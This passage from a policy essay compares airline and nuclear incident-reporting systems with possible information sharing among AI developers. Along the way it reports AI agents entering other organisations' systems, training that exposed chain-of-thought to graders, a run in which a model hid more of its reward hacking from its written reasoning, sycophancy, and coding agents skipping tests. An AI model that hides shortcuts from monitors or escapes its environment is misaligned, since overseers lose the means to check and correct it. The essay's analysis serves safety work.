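| Who reports, and to whom | Airlines and other operators, to MITRE | Utilities, to INPO |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety |
| How close to harm | Mostly hazards and near misses | Equipment failures, near misses and accidents |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Members must take part; many events are reportable by law |
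| Anonymity | Names removed | Members can see which plant it was |
| What happens next | Studies and benchmarks | Recommendations and follow-up visits |

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems combine learning with punishment, because a company that expects a fine will report less. They suggest using separate systems for each. INPO is a partial exception because it grades its members. It can do this without losing many reports because plants must report so much to the NRC anyway. AI developers mostly have no such requirement, so an exchange that graded them might receive fewer reports.

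Their review also suggests that an exchange limited to developers would miss a lot of information. An earlier, longer version, Wei and Heim (2025), cites a study of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife, which found that air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7%. Knowledge about AI incidents is likely to be at least as scattered, among developers, the businesses that use their models, and the public. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, make the related point that many risks may appear only after a model is in use.

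The framework is more useful for designing a system than for predicting whether companies will join one. It also leaves out security incidents, in which outsiders compromise an AI system, although jailbreaks are among the main things the Forum's members exchange.

### The eight conditions in 2026

The ratings below are judgments, on the same scale as the earlier ones for airlines and nuclear operators.

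| Condition | AI developers | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Uncertain | A disaster would probably hurt everyone; a smaller incident might help rivals |
| Similar technology | Fairly strong | Rivals make the same mistakes, though some fixes don't carry over |
| Safety knowledge separable from commercial advantage | Mixed | Strong for test environments, weak for training methods |
| A regulator in the background | Weak in the US, stronger in the EU | No US agency licenses frontier developers |
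| Legal protection | Weak | Little protection beyond cyber threats |
| A trusted intermediary | Partial | The Forum passes on information but doesn't inspect anyone |
| Countable events | Weak | No common definitions or rates |
| A stable membership | Moderate | Few companies, but an uncertain future |

### Does one developer's accident hurt the others?

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic entered other organizations' computers. No one has yet reliably measured whether customers then moved to rivals or became warier of AI in general. This would be difficult because developers release new models so often that customers always have other reasons to switch.

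The best evidence of shared fate among AI developers is political. All six signatories of the White House accord, including Nvidia, accepted the same commitments. In Britain, a parliamentary committee treated the escapes as a problem with AI regulation in general. Regulation was also one of the main ways that Chernobyl and the DC-10 crash in Chicago hurt other companies. But the accord is voluntary, so it hasn't yet hurt the uninvolved companies much.

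Competition discourages AI developers from sharing safety information, as it did airlines that served the same markets. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell similar services to many of the same customers, and a business can often switch quickly from one company's model to another's. This mattered less in 2026 than it might have, because several leading developers had incidents and customers had no obviously safer alternative.

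The size of an accident probably also affects whether it harms other developers. If an agent shut down a hospital network, governments might restrict every developer, but if it deleted one customer's files, that customer might switch to a rival. Bhardwaj's description of AI companies as "hostages of one another" therefore fits a disaster better than the smaller incidents that have happened so far.

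Developers can benefit from sharing safety information even if a rival's accident does them little harm, provided that the sharing is mutual and its cost is low. In the two-company model, a company loses 1,000 from its own accident and S from a rival's. Mutual sharing at a cost of 3 is worthwhile as long as S is above −400, so it can benefit even companies that gain from a rival's accident, if they gain less than 400.

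### Three companies, one mistake

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers read it for signs that a model intends to cheat. During training, a grader, often another AI model, scores the model's work. Developers usually try to keep the grader from seeing the reasoning, because a model that loses points for admitting to bad behavior may learn to stop admitting it.

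*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples.

The article praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI later built software to detect it and found it in its own past training runs too, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. In October 2026 Google described a similar accident in a small training run.

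Three rivals had therefore made the same mistake, which is strong evidence that their technology is similar enough for sharing to be useful. OpenAI had seemed to be the company that had solved the problem until it searched its records, so a good reputation was a poor substitute for checking.

Some of the remedies would work at almost any AI developer. The article on Anthropic suggests inspecting 100 random samples of the grader's input. If 8% of samples expose the reasoning, the chance of missing all of them is only about 1 in 4,000. But if only 0.01% do, the chance of catching the error is about 1%. For rare errors, engineers can change only the reasoning and see whether the score moves. The article estimates that a process to catch most such errors would take one person a couple of weeks. INPO could have put advice like this in a recommendation to every plant.

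### When does a safety lesson reveal how a model was trained?

A developer can explain how an agent got out of a test environment without revealing much about the agent, but lessons about training are harder to separate from trade secrets.

OpenAI showed Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, a draft of its report on the grading mistake. Redwood's reviewer found that the draft lacked crucial information, and OpenAI added answers to the most important questions. But the published report still didn't say how much OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. The reviewer called this the most important missing fact and explained that it is commercially sensitive.

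The amount of training matters because a weak effect can add up over a long run. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. If seeing the reasoning changed its score 1% of the time, that would affect 1.5 billion tokens (short pieces of text) in a run of ten trillion, which the reviewer thought possible, but only 1.5 million in a run a thousand times smaller. OpenAI knows the size of the run, but a rival trying to judge the danger to its own models doesn't.

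A full account of a failure can also reveal what a company has been trying. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recounts that OpenAI suspected the cause was a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI described these changes in general terms, but disclosing the exact combination would have shown rivals a good deal about how it trains its models.

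Unlike airline passengers, AI customers can often tell which product is safer. A programming agent that skips the tests meant to check its work is both less safe and a worse product. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If one company finds a better way to stop its models from cheating, it has a commercial reason to keep the method to itself.

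This is an obstacle to copying the airlines' norm, but developers can tell rivals about a failure, the test that finds it and how often it happens while keeping the training method secret. An intermediary could also see the size of a training run in confidence and tell members only whether the effect was large enough to worry about.

Fear of embarrassment is a separate barrier to sharing. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* thought that companies' lawyers and press staff might approve research for sharing with other developers even if they wouldn't approve it for publication. If so, a confidential exchange would bring out lessons that companies now withhold to protect their reputations.

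### Who would make developers take part?

INPO could rely on the NRC to close a badly run plant, but the Frontier Model Forum has no such backing. Lawfare points out that it lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. The Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) notes that developers may voluntarily brief officials about new capabilities or early test results. However, an official who hears something alarming may have no power to act on it.

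Reporting laws could still help an exchange. By November 2025, Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions that required reports on incidents involving general-purpose AI: China, the EU, California and South Korea. INPO got most of its early material from reports that plants had to send to the NRC. An AI exchange could do the same, but only if the laws covered near misses and let the exchange see the reports.

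Insurers might provide some of the pressure. The researchers Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI coverage in ways that reward safety. A LawAI article suggests instead that insurers could identify and spread good practices. The nuclear case supports LawAI's view in principle, but the nuclear utilities' insurer can base its premiums on INPO's grades, and AI insurers have no comparable ratings. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore have the better case for now.

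Governments could also create shared fate by law. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* found that scholars look to nuclear liability law for ways to handle large-scale harm from AI. If every developer had to help pay for a disaster, as reactor owners do, each would have a stake in its rivals' safety. Developers might also resist joining such a scheme with companies they consider reckless.

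Legal protection for reports is weak. SAFE offers no safe harbor, and existing law mainly helps companies that exchange information about cyber threats. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. When companies share lessons from incidents, the antitrust risk is probably smaller than they fear. They have more reason to be cautious about lawsuits from people harmed by a model, because a frank report could become evidence.

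Developers also lack an intermediary as strong as NASA or INPO. Wei and Heim call NASA's reporting system the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting to an agency that doesn't regulate the people who report. NIST might fill that role for AI, since it writes standards and doesn't punish companies. For inspections, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes independent assessments of leading developers' safety and security practices. Redwood's review shows that outsiders can improve a company's account of a mistake, but OpenAI decided what to show Redwood. INPO's teams, by contrast, visit the plant and can look for problems that its managers haven't mentioned.

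### What would be AI's unstable approach?

An unstable approach is easy to count because aircraft record it automatically, and it is common enough to study before it causes an accident.

The closest match for AI agents is probably a blocked attempt to do something without permission, such as opening a private file or connecting from a test environment to the internet. Software can log the attempt whether or not anyone wants to report it, and some of these attempts would become break-ins if the barrier failed.

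Comparing companies' rates would be harder. Landings are much alike, but an agent's task can take a minute or a working day. Suppose two agents each make ten blocked attempts in 1,000 tasks, and the first agent's tasks take one minute each while the second's take eight hours. Their rates per task are equal, but the first agent's rate per hour is 480 times as high. Members of an exchange would have to agree on the unit and on what counts as an attempt before a benchmark would be meaningful.

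They would also need the right records. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping an agent's activity logs, system documentation, and information about the tools it used. Public incident databases usually lack an agent's reasoning, and businesses that use a model may not have it either. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reported complaints from developers after Google stopped showing them the raw reasoning of its Gemini models. When the reasoning is hidden in this way, only the AI developer has the full record, whereas airlines hold their own flight recordings.

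Even when a company has the reasoning, its training methods can make the record unreliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. These shortcuts, known as reward hacking, earn a high score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

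- Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%.
- Words about shortcuts in its reasoning became 61% less frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, a model that began with 100 shortcuts (11 unmentioned) ended with 126 (about 46 unmentioned). Someone who counted only the words would have seen a large improvement. In a comparable run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant after Google stopped exposing the reasoning, so the penalty is the likely cause.

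Pilots' reports have a similar weakness, so flight recordings are a useful check on them. Developers likewise need to base their counts on what a model did and use its reasoning as additional evidence.

### Will the same companies still be sharing in five years?

The Forum has only six members, so they can easily notice if one never contributes. But the threat of exclusion matters only to a company that expects the exchange to last. Many people in AI expect the next few years to decide who leads the industry, which could make future cooperation seem less valuable.

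The two-company model gives a rough idea of how much confidence they need. Suppose that if a company withholds its reports, it benefits for one year, and then its rival stops sharing for good.

| S | Cost of sharing | Yearly chance of the exchange continuing needed to make sharing worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3 | 20% |
| −300 | 3 | 90% |
| −300 | 1 | 50% |

In the second row, mutual sharing is worth only 0.5 a year to each company, while taking the rival's reports and giving nothing is worth 5. A company will give up that 5 only if it is very sure the exchange will continue. Cutting the cost of sharing to 1 raises the yearly value of mutual sharing to 2.5, so the company needs much less confidence. If developers do profit from one another's accidents, legal protection and a simple reporting process become more important because they lower that cost.

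### Attackers and short-lived models

A report about a risky landing approach does little to help someone who wants to cause a crash, but anyone who reads a working jailbreak can use it. Wei and Heim therefore distinguish safety hazards, which companies need to share in order to learn, from security flaws, which can be dangerous to share.

The risk that a shared jailbreak leaks grows with the number of companies that receive it. Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking it before the others have fixed their models. With five recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. With 120, it is about 91%. A wider exchange helps more companies, but it may have to delay the details or send members only a test that checks whether their models are vulnerable. Security companies have long experience with such delays, so the risk of leaks is more a reason to share carefully than to avoid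 sharing.

AI models also change much faster than aircraft or reactors. CAST can spend years on a change because airlines will fly the same aircraft for decades. An AI developer may replace a model before an exchange finishes studying it, and a benchmark from last year may be of little use for evaluating this year's agents.

But many lessons are about how people build and test models, and those stay useful longer. For example, Anthropic's exposure error affected three models before anyone caught it. INPO makes a similar argument to reactor start-ups. AI companies can also install some fixes within days, so sharing lessons quickly could keep them from repeating a mistake in the next model.

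### Three lessons through two channels

The table shows what two hypothetical channels for AI developers, one modeled on ASIAS and the other on INPO, would pass on in three cases. The first and third cases are invented.

| Lesson | ASIAS-style channel | INPO-style channel |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak works on four companies' models | Each member's success rate against the jailbreak, compared with the group's | A prompt warning that names the affected models, with a test and suggested defenses |
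| Google's penalty reached the model's reasoning | Rates of mentioned and unmentioned shortcuts, without company names | An account of the mistake, a recommended check, and a follow-up visit |
| A fix works only with one company's training method | The improvement at one unnamed company | The problem, the test and the result to aim for, but not the method |

The INPO-style channel suits the jailbreak better, because members need a warning before attackers find the same flaw. A company could send the warning on the day it discovered the flaw, and engineers at other companies could call the sender with questions. An ASIAS-style channel would take longer, because it would have to collect and compare data. It would be useful later if the data showed that one kind of jailbreak kept working after companies thought they had fixed it. The Forum's existing exchange resembles the INPO-style warning,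 but nobody visits members to check how they responded.

Google's case needs both channels. An ASIAS-style pool could show whether unmentioned shortcuts were rising across the industry. But if it collected only the shortcuts that models mentioned, a company with this problem would look unusually safe against the benchmark. Through the INPO-style channel, members would receive instructions to change a model's reasoning, check whether the grader's score moved, and look for the error in past runs. Inspectors could later ask to see the results.

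Google published this case, so rivals can already read about it. But the finding, like Alibaba's account of the agent its firewall caught, is easy to miss, because it is in section 3.4.5.2 of a long report. An exchange could send the finding directly to the people who run training at other companies.

For the third case, suppose a company cuts its model's rate of cheating from 4% to 2% with a grader built around its own training data. Through an ASIAS-style channel, rivals would learn that such a reduction is possible, and with so few members they might guess who achieved it. An INPO-style channel could describe the problem and let each company choose a remedy, as INPO does for utilities. If a rival sent an engineer through that channel to help, as Exelon did for Entergy, the engineer might also learn the company's training secrets.

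Neither channel needs the full method. If the method worked poorly elsewhere and cut a rival's risk of an accident by only 0.1 percentage points, it would be worth 1 to the rival on the model's scale, while sharing it would still cost 3. The exchange would be worthwhile only if S were above 2,000, meaning that a rival's accident cost a company more than twice as much as an accident of its own.

Companies can't always tell in advance whether a fix will carry over to another company's models. Researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood are working on part of this problem. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait, such as cheating, more common, and tests it on different training setups. With a common measure, a company could tell its rivals how strongly a fix discouraged cheating,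 and they could look for their own way to get the same effect.
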